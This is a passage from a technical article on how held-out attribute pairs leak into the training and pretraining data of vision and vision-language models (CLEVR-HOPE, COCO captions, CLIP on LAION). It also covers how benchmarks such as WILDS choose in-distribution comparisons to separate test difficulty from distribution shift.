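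Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that CoGenT left the distribution of questions unchanged, so the withheld combinations can still appear in the training text. Justin Johnson, CLEVR's first author, posted a version of the question generator online under the name jcjohnson, and its code shows how this can happen. For an existence question, it lists the descriptions that match something in the scene and adds an equal number of random ones that are meant to match nothing. It makes each random description by picking a value or a blank for each attribute, without checking which combinations occur in the images.

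If CoGenT's questions came from this procedure, the leak was large, because about two in nine of the added descriptions would name a colour and shape that no training image shows together. The script picks from eight colours and a blank, so it has a 4 in 9 chance of picking one of the four colours that cubes never have in training. It picks from three shapes and a blank, so it has a 1 in 4 chance of picking "cube". The chance of both is 1 in 9, and cylinders add another 1 in 9.

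If red cubes are removed only from the images, the answer to "Are there any red cubes?" is always "no". In a question such as "How many things are either red cubes or small spheres?", the red cubes never add to the total. The generator balances answers only across each question family as a whole, so extra "yes" answers for other descriptions can hide the fact that one phrase always gets "no".

The drop from 85% to 51% probably has a different cause. Those questions asked for the colour of an object in the image, so the colour was in the answer and not in the question. The leak should matter more for existence and counting questions, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues don't measure its effect. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, still describes CoGenT as "keeping other factors controlled", which is fair for the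 images but not for the questions.

### Why a search for the words isn't enough

The obvious repair is to search the questions for "rubber cylinder" and delete the matches. This fails in several ways.

A text filter has to catch synonyms as well as the exact words. Johnson's script sometimes writes "matte" for rubber, "shiny" or "metallic" for metal, "block" for cube and "ball" for sphere. One of the test questions that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues print for the rubber cylinder split mentions a "tiny matte cylinder". The filter also has to catch pairs whose words are not adjacent. "Large" and "metal" can be worded together in six ways, and a colour may separate the two words, as in "big red shiny block".

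A looser search, for any question with a word for rubber and the word "cylinder", also finds questions that don't describe a rubber cylinder. For example, "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the rubber cube?" contains both words, but the cylinder may well be metal. Most questions deleted by mistake would mention two or more objects, so the training set would have too few of the multi-step questions that the complex test relies on.

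A withheld pair can also be split between a question and its answer. One training question in CLEVR-HOPE asks for the shape of a blue metallic object, and the answer is "cylinder". That is fine when the withheld pair is rubber cylinders. If metal cylinders were withheld instead, this question would expose the model to the combination even though the phrase "metal cylinder" never appears.

Finally, a question can describe an object by its relation to another one. For example, "What size is the cylinder made of the same material as the matte block?" refers to a rubber cylinder but doesn't describe the cylinder as "rubber" or "matte".

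Filtering the images first solves part of this. A question that asks for an attribute needs a real object, so if no image contains a rubber cylinder, no answer can complete the pair. For the same reason, a description that must pick out exactly one object can't refer to a rubber cylinder. Counting and existence questions can still refer to one because they don't need a matching object. For example, "How many cylinders are made of the same material as the matte block?" is valid in a scene without rubber cylinders, and after filtering its answer is always zero.

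### Filtering with scene annotations

Synthetic data makes an exact filter possible, because the generator keeps a record of every object in a scene and of the program behind each question. The filter can work in two steps:

1. Drop any scene in which a single object is listed as both rubber and a cylinder.
2. Run each remaining question's program and note what it requires of the objects at each step. Drop the question if it ever looks for something that is both rubber and a cylinder.

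Running a question's program lets the filter catch combinations expressed through relations. The program for "How many cylinders are made of the same material as the matte block?" selects rubber things, then cubes among them, and takes the single match. It then collects all the other objects of the same material, keeps the cylinders and counts them. The word "rubber" applies only to the cube, but running the program shows that "the same material" means rubber, so the filter can detect that the last selection is for rubber cylinders. The question "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the rubber cube?" stays because its program never requires one object to be both rubber and a cylinder.

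For CLEVR-HOPE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues filtered the questions as well as the images. In the complex OOD test, every image contains at least one object with the withheld pair and every question refers to the pair, so the pair is new in both the picture and the wording. They don't say how their filter treats counting questions that reach the pair through a relation, so anyone reusing the data for a fine comparison should check for such questions.

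The second step slightly changes the balance of answers. Once no image contains the pair, the answer to every direct question about whether it exists is "no", so deleting these questions removes only "no" answers. In Johnson's script, a random description has a 1 in 3 chance of including rubber and a 1 in 4 chance of including cylinder, so about 1 in 12 include both. If half of the existence questions had the answer "no" before the deletion, about 48% do afterwards. A designer can avoid this shift by filtering while the generator is still balancing the answers.

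### Approximating the filter on photographs

Photographs don't come with a record of what they show, so Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) had to work from captions in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*. They used COCO, a collection of 123,287 photographs with five captions each, and chose 24 pairs of a noun with an adjective or a verb, such as "black cat" and "eat horse" (a horse eating).

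For each noun, verb and adjective, they used a set of synonyms, partly taken from earlier work and partly written by hand. Software reduced each caption's words to their dictionary forms and parsed its grammar, so that "black" counted towards "black cat" only if it described the cat and not, for example, the sofa. If any of a photograph's five captions contained a withheld pair, they removed the photograph from training. Each validation and test photograph had at least one caption containing a withheld pair.

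Captions don't always mention a pair that the photograph shows. When at least one of a photograph's five captions mentioned a pair, on average only 1.57 of them did. Some photographs must therefore show a black cat that no caption calls black, and these stay in the training set.

How many there are can be roughly estimated, though Nikolaus and colleagues don't do so. Suppose each caption writer mentions the pair independently with the same probability p. Among photographs with at least one mention, the average number of mentions is then

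$$\frac{5p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

This equals 1.57 when p is about 0.23. The chance that all five writers leave the pair out is (1 − p)⁵, or about 27%. So for every 100 photographs the filter removes, nearly 40 others that show the pair would remain. The true number is probably higher, because some black cats are much less noticeable than others and writers tend to skip the same ones.

These leftover images resemble the always-"no" questions. Every black cat left in training comes with five captions that don't call it a black cat, so a captioning model could learn to leave out the colour.

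In 2019, Nikolaus and colleagues had two captioning models each write five captions per test photograph and counted how often at least one contained the pair. The models succeeded for 3.0% and 6.5% of photographs. The better one reached 33.3% when trained on the full data, which included the pairs. Even that score is low because a good caption may omit the particular property in the pair. For photographs where all five human captions contained the pair, the score rose to 75.2%.

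When the models failed, they usually named the objects correctly but dropped or changed the adjective. For example, one described a small plane as a white and green airplane. A separate model, which ranked existing captions by how well they fitted a photograph, scored 46.3% when trained without the pairs and 47.0% with them. Recognising the combination was apparently much easier than describing it, though the leftover photographs may have helped the ranking model.

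In CLEVR-HOPE, a failure on the complex test could come from the unfamiliar object or the unfamiliar phrase. A designer could separate these causes by adding test questions that involve a rubber cylinder without naming it, such as how many cylinders are in the scene.

Nikolaus and colleagues also trained their models' word representations from scratch, because pretrained ones come from unfiltered text. At web scale, filtering by caption is often the only practical choice. *CREPE* (2023), a benchmark for vision-language models, parses the captions of training sets such as LAION-400M to decide which combinations are new. It counts a combination as unseen if the captions don't name it, though the images may still show it.

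### How filtering thins out crowded scenes

Removing images can change the training set in a way that has nothing to do with the pair. A scene with more objects is more likely to contain a rubber cylinder, so a filter that discards whole scenes discards crowded ones more often. If a share p of all objects have the withheld pair and the objects in a scene are independent, a scene with n objects survives with probability

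$$(1-p)^n$$

CLEVR draws attribute values evenly, so p is 1 divided by the attribute diversity, the number of possible value combinations for the two attribute types. For example, one object in six is a rubber cylinder, and one in 24 is a cyan cylinder. The table gives the effect for four pairs, assuming that scenes of three to ten objects are initially equally common, averaging 6.5 objects. The last column gives the average for scenes that contain the pair, the ones available for an OOD test.

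| Withheld pair | Share of objects | Three-object scenes kept | Ten-object scenes kept | Average objects, scenes without the pair | Average objects, scenes with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rubber | 1 in 4 | 42% | 6% | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Rubber cylinder | 1 in 6 | 58% | 16% | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Cyan rubber | 1 in 16 | 82% | 52% | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Cyan cylinder | 1 in 24 | 88% | 65% | 6.3 | 7.2 |

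If rubber cylinders were withheld, scenes in the training set and ID test would average 5.6 objects, because both go through the same filter, while scenes in the OOD test would average 7.0. Part of the systematicity gap could then come from the extra objects. The difference in object count is also nearly twice as large for "large rubber" as for "cyan cylinder". Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found larger gaps for pairs with low attribute diversity, and a difference in object count would push the results in the same direction.

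It isn't clear whether removing rubber cylinders made crowded scenes rarer in CLEVR-HOPE's training images. Neither the paper nor its datasheet mentions rebalancing scene size. In the datasheet, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues describe the training images as random draws from all valid scenes of three to ten objects without the pair, which fits two procedures. If the generator makes whole scenes and discards those with a rubber cylinder, crowded scenes become rarer. If it fixes the number of objects first and retries with that number until the scene has no rubber cylinder, the share of crowded scenes stays the same.

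The images reused from CLEVR don't settle it either. On the assumptions above, only about 23,000 of CLEVR's 70,000 training images have no rubber cylinder. CLEVR-HOPE's training set for that pair has about 62,000 images, so most of them must be new, and the new ones could have any mix of sizes. The dataset includes the scene records, so anyone can count the objects in each test set and compare.

For a new dataset, the simplest solution is to build scenes only from the kinds of object allowed in training, instead of filtering finished scenes. Kapl and colleagues do this, placing three to six objects in each scene, so the withheld kinds don't affect how many objects a scene contains. A designer who copies this should apply the same restriction to the random descriptions in the questions, since Kapl and colleagues' question generator is also adapted from CLEVR's.

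With existing images, the designer can thin out the smaller scenes until every size is equally common again, but this discards more images than the plain filter. For rubber cylinders, it would keep 16% of the original images instead of 33%. Scene size also needs to be controlled in the test set. One way is to fix the number of objects, place one rubber cylinder and fill the remaining places from the allowed kinds.

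## Models pretrained on data nobody filtered

The filters described so far clean only the data that the designer controls, and few models today are trained on that data alone. A developer usually pretrains a model on a large, general collection, and the designer then fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set. If the pretraining collection contained photographs of ice hockey pucks, the model has already been trained on images of rubber cylinders, however carefully the designer filtered the fine-tuning set.

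This kind of leakage raises the OOD score and leaves the ID score about the same, so a model that has memorised rubber cylinders looks like one that can combine "rubber" with "cylinder". Pretraining can also narrow the gap between the scores legitimately, by giving the model more examples of rubber things and of cylinders separately. A designer can't tell from the gap alone which of these happened.

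### LXMERT with and without pretraining

To check for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained two versions of LXMERT on every CLEVR-HOPE split. One started from its developers' pretrained weights. The other started from random weights, so it had no earlier training on images paired with text. These are the average systematicity gaps after training on 560,000 examples, in percentage points:

| Attribute diversity | Complex tests, pretrained | Complex tests, from scratch | Minimal tests, pretrained | Minimal tests, from scratch |
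|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 16 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| 6 | −8.2 | −9.3 | −12.2 | −11.0 |
| 4 | −13.3 | −13.8 | −17.6 | −14.2 |

If pretraining had revealed the held-out pairs to the model, the pretrained model should have clearly smaller gaps. Its gaps are smaller by about a point at most on the complex tests, and larger on the minimal tests.

Even the one-point difference at diversity 6 may be due to chance. The averages and standard deviations for individual pairs imply that three of the 30 pretrained runs in that group collapsed to roughly 20% accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. These runs have almost no gap, so they pull the average gap towards zero. Without them, the pretrained model's gap is about −9.2, compared with −9.3 for the model trained from scratch.

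The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the pretrained version also used a learning rate five times as high and fewer than half as many training steps.

An easier check is to test the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues took an LXMERT model already fine-tuned on another question-answering dataset and asked it simple questions about one attribute at a time, such as how many cyan objects a scene contained. Its best counting score for any attribute value was 49.1%. The model therefore probably had little usable knowledge of CLEVR's rubber cylinders, though fine-tuning might still bring out knowledge that the questions missed.

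Both versions of LXMERT, however, used the same pretrained object detector, a network that finds the objects in a picture and passes a numerical description of each to the rest of the model. Its 65 million parameters stayed frozen while the other 209 million were trained. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may already represent attributes such as shape, and may give LXMERT some systematic structure. The version trained from scratch therefore rules out exposure through paired images and text, but not through the detector. Their other model, Tensor-NMN, doesn't rule out such exposure either, because it also has a frozen pretrained image network.

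*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence, from CLEVR scenes, of how much knowledge in one part of a model helps another. The researchers withheld certain concepts when training a model to generate images, but kept them when training the same model to understand images. In the example pictures, the model sometimes got withheld spatial relations, sizes and object counts right, but consistently failed on withheld colours and shapes. So what a model learns in one kind of training can help it in another, to a degree that depends on the concept. To prevent this kind of leakage in CLEVR-HOPE, a designer would have to train a detector on the filtered scenes too.

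### Test classes in the pretraining set

Researchers met the same problem earlier in zero-shot learning, the task of recognising classes for which a model has no training images. The model instead gets a description of each new class, such as a list of attributes, and has to match images to descriptions. Most methods used image features from a network pretrained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, and nobody had made sure that the "unseen" classes were missing from those 1,000.

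Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared the lists. In Animals with Attributes (AWA1), a standard dataset, the ImageNet classes included six of the ten test classes, among them the giant panda and the hippopotamus. Xian and colleagues drew new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them among ImageNet's 1,000, and ran 13 methods on both versions. The accuracies below, in per cent, are averages over those 13 methods:

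| Dataset | Test classes found in ImageNet's 1,000 | Old split | New split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 45.3 | 44.5 |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| AWA1 (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| aPY (mixed objects) | 7 of 12 | 31.4 | 32.0 |

In the first three rows, the drop in accuracy seems to grow with the share of test classes found in ImageNet's 1,000. On AWA1 every method's accuracy fell, and SAE's fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. The ranking of methods across the datasets also changed, with SYNC falling from second place to seventh.

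The last row, aPY, is an exception. It had nearly the same share of overlapping classes as AWA1, yet its average hardly moved. The test classes in a new split may be easier or harder than the old ones, and in aPY the number of training images also fell by more than half, from 12,695 to 5,932. The difference between results on an old split and a clean one therefore doesn't measure leakage alone. Xian and colleagues also report that every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the other test classes. This is more direct evidence of leakage, although the classes in ImageNet's 1,000 could also be easier to recognise.

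The same split can keep test classes out of one network's pretraining data but not another's. SYNC's published score on SUN was 62.8%, using features from a network pretrained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes that shares classes with SUN. Xian and colleagues got 59.1% with ImageNet features. Comparing class names can also miss an overlap. An earlier correction for video had compared only the labels, so *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) excludes test classes that resemble a pretraining class in either meaning or appearance.

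### Pruning the images closest to the test

Someone can read through a list of 1,000 training classes, but a web collection has no such list. CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of images with captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text fits best. It did very well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet's classes that is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs. But the web is full of sketches, so the set may not be OOD for CLIP.

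Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, and of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then removed the images that made LAION more similar to the test than ImageNet is:

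1. Measure the similarity s of two images by comparing the numerical representations that a CLIP model gives them.
2. For each test image t, find its closest image in ImageNet's training set, at similarity s*(t).
3. Delete every LAION image x for which s(t, x) > s*(t) for any test image t.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on what is left.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from 200 million deduplicated LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-Sketch, their rule for removing images too similar to the test images deleted 8.3 million, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The deletion therefore reduced CLIP's 36-point lead by about 5 points, and they concluded that high similarity between training and test images can't be the main explanation for that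 lead.

The paper does not call the remaining 44.8% a true OOD score, because the rule removed only LAION's closest matches to each test image. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and chairs stayed in the training data.

### Removing a whole visual style

A year later, a group with the same first author set out to train CLIP without renditions, which include sketches, drawings, paintings and clip art (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture preserved fine texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and accepted an image only above the confidence level at which the classifier was right 98% of the time on validation data. This left 57 million natural images, which they named LAION-Natural.

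They trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on a random sample of LAION of the same size. The accuracies are in per cent, averaged over several test sets of each type:

| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

The two models are almost equally accurate on photographs, so the gap on renditions can't simply be the result of the filter producing a worse training set. Accuracy on renditions recovered when the researchers replaced some of the natural images with renditions. They also found that the test sets were mixed. After they removed photographs and ambiguous images from the rendition tests, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8% and its comparison model scored 39.6%. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate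 as its comparison model at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images.

Even this filter lets through a small share of images that aren't natural. Its precision for natural images was 98% on the validation data used to set the threshold and 95% on separate test data. Between 1 and 3 million of the 57 million images may therefore not be natural, though many of these could be ambiguous pictures rather than outright drawings. The filter also discarded about three in five natural images.

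### Why the two CLIP experiments seem to disagree

A 2023 study found that similarity to the test set explains little of CLIP's success on sketches, while a 2024 study found that exposure to renditions explains much of it. Both can be true, because the 2023 training set still contained many renditions after it was pruned against six test sets at once. When the 2024 group ran its classifiers on the pruned set, at least 6.4% of the images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. Roughly 12 million of 16 million clear renditions remained.

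The experiments tested different kinds of generalisation. The pruned training data still contained plenty of sketches and plenty of photographs of dogs, but not the sketches of dogs most similar to the test images. This loosely resembles holding out a pair, since less similar sketches of dogs could remain. The filtered data contained almost no renditions at all, which is closer to withholding a value. The earlier report by Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP can generalise from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to sketches of dogs. Together, the results suggest that it largely can, and that it does much worse without the sketches of cats.

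The examples a designer has to remove from the pretraining data therefore depend on the claim being tested. Removing those that combine a particular style and object would be enough to test whether a model can recombine the two when both are familiar, but testing whether it can handle an unfamiliar style requires removing every example of that style.

### Counting exposure

Retraining CLIP takes days on several processors, and most designers cannot retrain a much larger model. Two studies from 2025 instead count what is in the pretraining data without changing it.

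In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started with 945 nouns from the captions of two photograph collections. They counted an object as present in a pretraining example if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then chose test items whose objects had all occurred in pretraining, but never all in the same example. A model succeeded on an item if its ten best guesses included the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph.

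CLIP did about as well on the unseen combinations as on the seen ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse when searching for captions. Its success rose steadily with the geometric mean of how often each object had occurred by itself. For two objects, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their counts, so one rare object lowers it a lot. For example, counts of 1,000,000 and 100 give 10,000. The pattern held for pretraining sets from 3 million to 400 million examples. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

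Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked at the pair and not only at its parts. Two common words will turn up together often by chance, so they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for that:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) is how often word a occurs in the captions and p(a, b) is how often the two words occur in the same caption. Suppose one word is in 1 caption in 1,000 and another is in 1 in 100. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1 caption in 100,000. If they occur together in 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3 (with natural logarithms). If they occur together in 1 in a million, the PMI is about −2.3. The logarithm would be undefined for pairs that never occur together, so Qu and Xie added a small constant to the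 counts.

Researchers generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object together with something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of pairs by PMI than for the bottom 5%. The largest CLIP model they tried still had a gap of 13.4 points. When they pasted a small picture of a second object into real photographs, the correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points.

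Wiedemer and colleagues found that new combinations hardly matter, while Qu and Xie found that the familiarity of the pair matters a good deal, but their tests differed. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, so even the "unseen" combinations were things that people do photograph together, whereas Qu and Xie deliberately included odd ones. Qu and Xie's generated pictures of odd pairs might also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to CLIP's training. In addition, "unseen" is a weak condition when a photograph contains many objects. A picture of a dog, a bench, a bicycle and an umbrella counts as unseen if the four never occurred together, even if every two of them did.

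### What captions leave out

Both studies rely on captions, so they miss whatever the caption writers left out, as the filter for COCO did. Qu and Xie list this among their limitations and say it is hard to check without people labelling the images. The omissions can matter a lot. When Wiedemer and colleagues used LAION-400M as the pretraining set, 17% of the test items were unseen combinations when CLIP searched for photographs, and 89% when it searched for captions. They attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently.

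A simple model shows what a count of zero is worth. Suppose N pretraining images show a pair, and each caption mentions it with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that no caption mentions it is

$$(1-m)^N$$

The largest N for which this chance is still at least 5% is an upper limit on how many images could plausibly show the pair when the caption count is zero:

| Chance that a caption mentions the pair | Images that could show it with a count of zero |
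|---|---|
| 23% | 11 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The first row uses the rate estimated earlier for COCO's captions. For a prominent pair such as a black cat, a count of zero in a web-scale collection would imply very little exposure. For something people rarely mention, such as the material of a cylinder in the background, it would rule out almost nothing. Requiring an image tagger to agree with the caption, as Wiedemer and colleagues did, guards against captions that name things the picture doesn't show, but doesn't help with objects the caption leaves out.

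The error affects the two studies differently. Hidden exposure would make "unseen" combinations look easier than they are, so Wiedemer and colleagues may overestimate CLIP's ability to recombine. Random errors in the counts would weaken Qu and Xie's correlation, so noise is unlikely to have produced it. The correlation could still be inflated if the pairs that captions omit are also the ones that are hard to see. A designer with access to the pretraining images could estimate m for the pair in question by labelling a random sample by hand.

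### When the pretraining data is secret

For most of the strongest models, nobody outside the developer can count what the training data contains. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that nobody can verify a benchmark of "unseen categories" for such models. They instead define out-of-distribution (OOD) data as things that training probably covered weakly, such as minor objects in a scene or familiar objects in unusual forms.

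To find them, Lin and colleagues use models trained like CLIP, which learn to pick an image's true caption from a set of candidates. In theory the best possible score for image x and caption c is

$$f(x,c) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,c) + b(x)$$

where b(x) depends only on the image. PMI here relates a picture to a description, not two words to each other. Since b(x) is the same for every caption of one image, a model's scores can show which descriptions fit that image unusually weakly. Lin and colleagues ran more than one such model, had people check the flagged items, and ended up with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. About 18,000 of these are items that the models agreed in flagging, and the other 22,000 are items that some models flagged and others did not. The ten vision-language models they tested did notably worse on them than on ordinary items.

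Selecting test items that some models handle badly is useful for finding weak spots, but it doesn't show what a model saw in pretraining. Other models trained on similar web data will probably find many of the same items hard. A CLIP-like model may score low because the objects are small or blurred, or because they were rare in its training data.

Public data can partly stand in for unreleased data. Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. When the encoder came from OpenAI, which hasn't released its training data, PMI computed from LAION still predicted accuracy. The correlation was 0.76 on questions about text in images and 0.73 on open-ended questions about photographs, with accuracy gaps of 10 and 13 points between the most and least familiar pairs. Different web collections evidently share many of the same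 common and rare pairs. Public data can therefore support a claim that accuracy falls as pairs get rarer, but not a claim that the unreleased collection contains no example of a particular pair.

When a model's training data is secret, its failures are also easier to interpret than its successes. If it fails on rubber cylinders but handles the familiar combinations well, possible exposure doesn't explain the failure, because having seen some rubber cylinders should only have helped. If it succeeds, it can answer questions about rubber cylinders, but it may have learned about them directly rather than by generalising. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning shows what the fine-tuning changed, but not how much that change depended on earlier training.

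Berlot-Attwell and colleagues likewise warn that the main risk of their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, is that someone will use it to measure systematicity in models that weren't trained on its splits. The original CLEVR images are public and include many rubber cylinders, so a general-purpose model may have trained on the combination that CLEVR-HOPE withholds.

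## Choosing the in-distribution comparison

Even when a withheld pair is missing from all of a model's training data, the systematicity gap depends on where the ID score comes from. The easiest way to get an ID score is to test the same model on new items that resemble its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents ten datasets whose test data comes from new hospitals, countries, years or users, explains that this comparison can mislead because the two scores come from different test sets, one of which may be harder.

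In the GlobalWheat dataset, a model has to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from Australia and North America. Farmers plant wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the test fields are denser, a model will do worse on them than on the European fields, even if it was trained only on fields like those in the test set.

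### Splitting the drop in two

To find out how much of a drop comes from harder items, the designer can train a reference model on data that includes the test condition, then give it the same OOD test. Write A_ID for the main model's accuracy on the ID test, A_OOD for its accuracy on the OOD test, and A_ref for the reference model's accuracy on the OOD test. Then

$$A_{ID} - A_{OOD} = \underbrace{(A_{ID} - A_{ref})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{ref} - A_{OOD})}_{\text{shift}}$$

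In an invented example, the main model scores 90 on the ID test and 70 on the OOD test, a drop of 20 points. The reference model, which has trained on the test condition, scores 80 on the OOD test. That is still 10 points below the main model's ID score, so those 10 points count as difficulty. The other 10 points count as shift, because they separate two models that were scored on the same test after different training.

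A different reference score would change the conclusion. At 88, shift would account for 18 of the 20 points in the drop, and at 72 it would account for only 2 and difficulty for the rest. At 95, the OOD test would be easier than the in-distribution test, with a difficulty term of −5 and a shift term of 25. The systematicity gap is this drop with its sign reversed, so it measures the effect of the held-out pair only if the difficulty term is close to zero.

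Koh and colleagues report enough for GlobalWheat to work this out for single places. Their reference model trained on the same number of photographs as the main model, but half of the test photographs replaced some of the European ones. Both models then took a test on the other half. The main model's ID score, on new photographs from Europe, was 77.1%. The scores come from standard models of 2020 and 2021, and the last three columns follow from them by subtraction:

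| Test photographs from | Reference model | Main model | Drop | Difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 2016 | 73.5 | 53.2 | 23.9 | 3.6 | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 61.1 | 42.4 | 18.7 |
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| All 21 sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 13.7 |

The shift reduced performance by about the same amount in Maricopa and Kansas, although the raw drop was much larger in Maricopa. The Maricopa photographs were hard for the reference model too, because they have strong contrast and many heads hidden under leaves. Each row for a single place is based on only 50 to 100 photographs, so small differences mean little.

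An easy test set can also hide the effect of a shift. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories. It was right for 75.4% of new reviews in those categories and 75.2% of clothing reviews, which it had not trained on. But a model trained on clothing reviews was right for 83.0% of them. Clothing reviews are easier to rate, and the shift had lowered the first model's accuracy by about 8 points.

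The formula counts all of the reference model's errors as difficulty. If that model learned the test condition badly, the difficulty term will be too large and the shift term too small.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in performance into a part due to a change in which inputs occur and a part due to a change in how the answers depend on the inputs. For CLEVR, that method would put the whole drop in the first part, since a question's program computes its answer in the same way whether or not the scene contains a rubber cylinder. It would not show how much of the drop comes from the questions being harder and how much from their being unfamiliar.

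### Five ways to get an in-distribution score

Training a reference model takes labelled data from the test condition, and designers often have little of it. Koh and colleagues describe five settings that make different compromises:

| Setting | The ID model trains on | The ID score comes from | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | The test condition only | The OOD test set | As much test-condition data as the main training set | Small, if the training sets match in size |
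| Mixed-to-test | The usual data, with some replaced by test-condition data | The rest of the OOD test set | Some test-condition data and another training run | Usually understates the shift |
| Train-to-train | The usual data | New items like the training data | Almost none | Mixes difficulty with shift |
| Average | The usual data | All groups together, against the worst group | Almost none | Mixes difficulty with shift |
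| Random split | A shuffle of all the data | The rest of the shuffle | Another training run | Changes the test set too |

Koh and colleagues did not use the test-to-test setting for any of the ten datasets, because it needs so much data. They did use it on data that they considered for the benchmark and left out. One such dataset records New York police stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon. Among the people flagged by a model trained on the whole city, 7.5% in the Bronx and 22.4% in Manhattan had a weapon. A model trained on the same number of stops, all from the Bronx, did no better there, at 7.4%, which suggests that the gap was not caused by too little training data from the Bronx. Koh and colleagues concluded that some groups are intrinsically harder to predict, perhaps because the police forms lack the necessary information.

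The mixed-to-test setting was their choice wherever it was practical. These are the results for three datasets, again with scores from 2020 and 2021:

| Dataset and shift | Main model, ID test | Reference model, OOD test | Main model, OOD test | Drop | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 16.3 |
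| RxRx1: genetic treatments of cells, new laboratory batches | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues could spare only one of the test hospital's ten slides for training. Their reference model therefore had little training data from that hospital, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than the 11.9 points they measured. For FMoW, the mixed setting also served as a check that one model can do well on both older and newer images. The reference model averaged 59.0% on the older images, close to the main model's 59.7%, and scored 4.4 points higher than the main model on the newer ones. If this type of model could not do well on both, a better training method would be unlikely to help.

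In RxRx1, the ordinary comparison instead made the shift look too small. Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of cells, since the ID test had slightly more of a rare type on which models do badly. The rare type came from 3 of the 33 batches in the ID test and 1 of the 14 in the OOD test, or 9% against 7%. Even if the model got every rare cell wrong and every other cell right, this would explain only 2 points of the 3.9-point difference in scores, so the mix can't be the whole explanation. The reference model also had an advantage that a designer should avoid. RxRx1 has two photographs of each well of cells, and the reference model was trained on one and tested on the other, so it may partly have recognised the wells. The equivalent mistake with CLEVR would be to train the reference model on the test scenes with different questions.

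Train-to-train comparisons are reasonable when the training and test conditions are interchangeable samples from one large pool. The iWildCam dataset has animal photographs from 323 automatic cameras, each assigned at random to training or testing. A drop in F1 (averaged over species) from 47.0 to 31.0 is therefore unlikely to come from harder test cameras alone. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most different, so there is no reason to treat it as interchangeable with the others.

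The average setting applies when every group occurs in training but some groups are rare. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, a toxicity classifier was right for 92.2% of comments overall and 56.0% in the worst of 16 groups, which are defined by the identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Part of the 36-point gap may arise because some groups are harder to classify, for example if annotators disagreed more about them. Koh and colleagues couldn't check this by training on one group at a time because the groups are too small.

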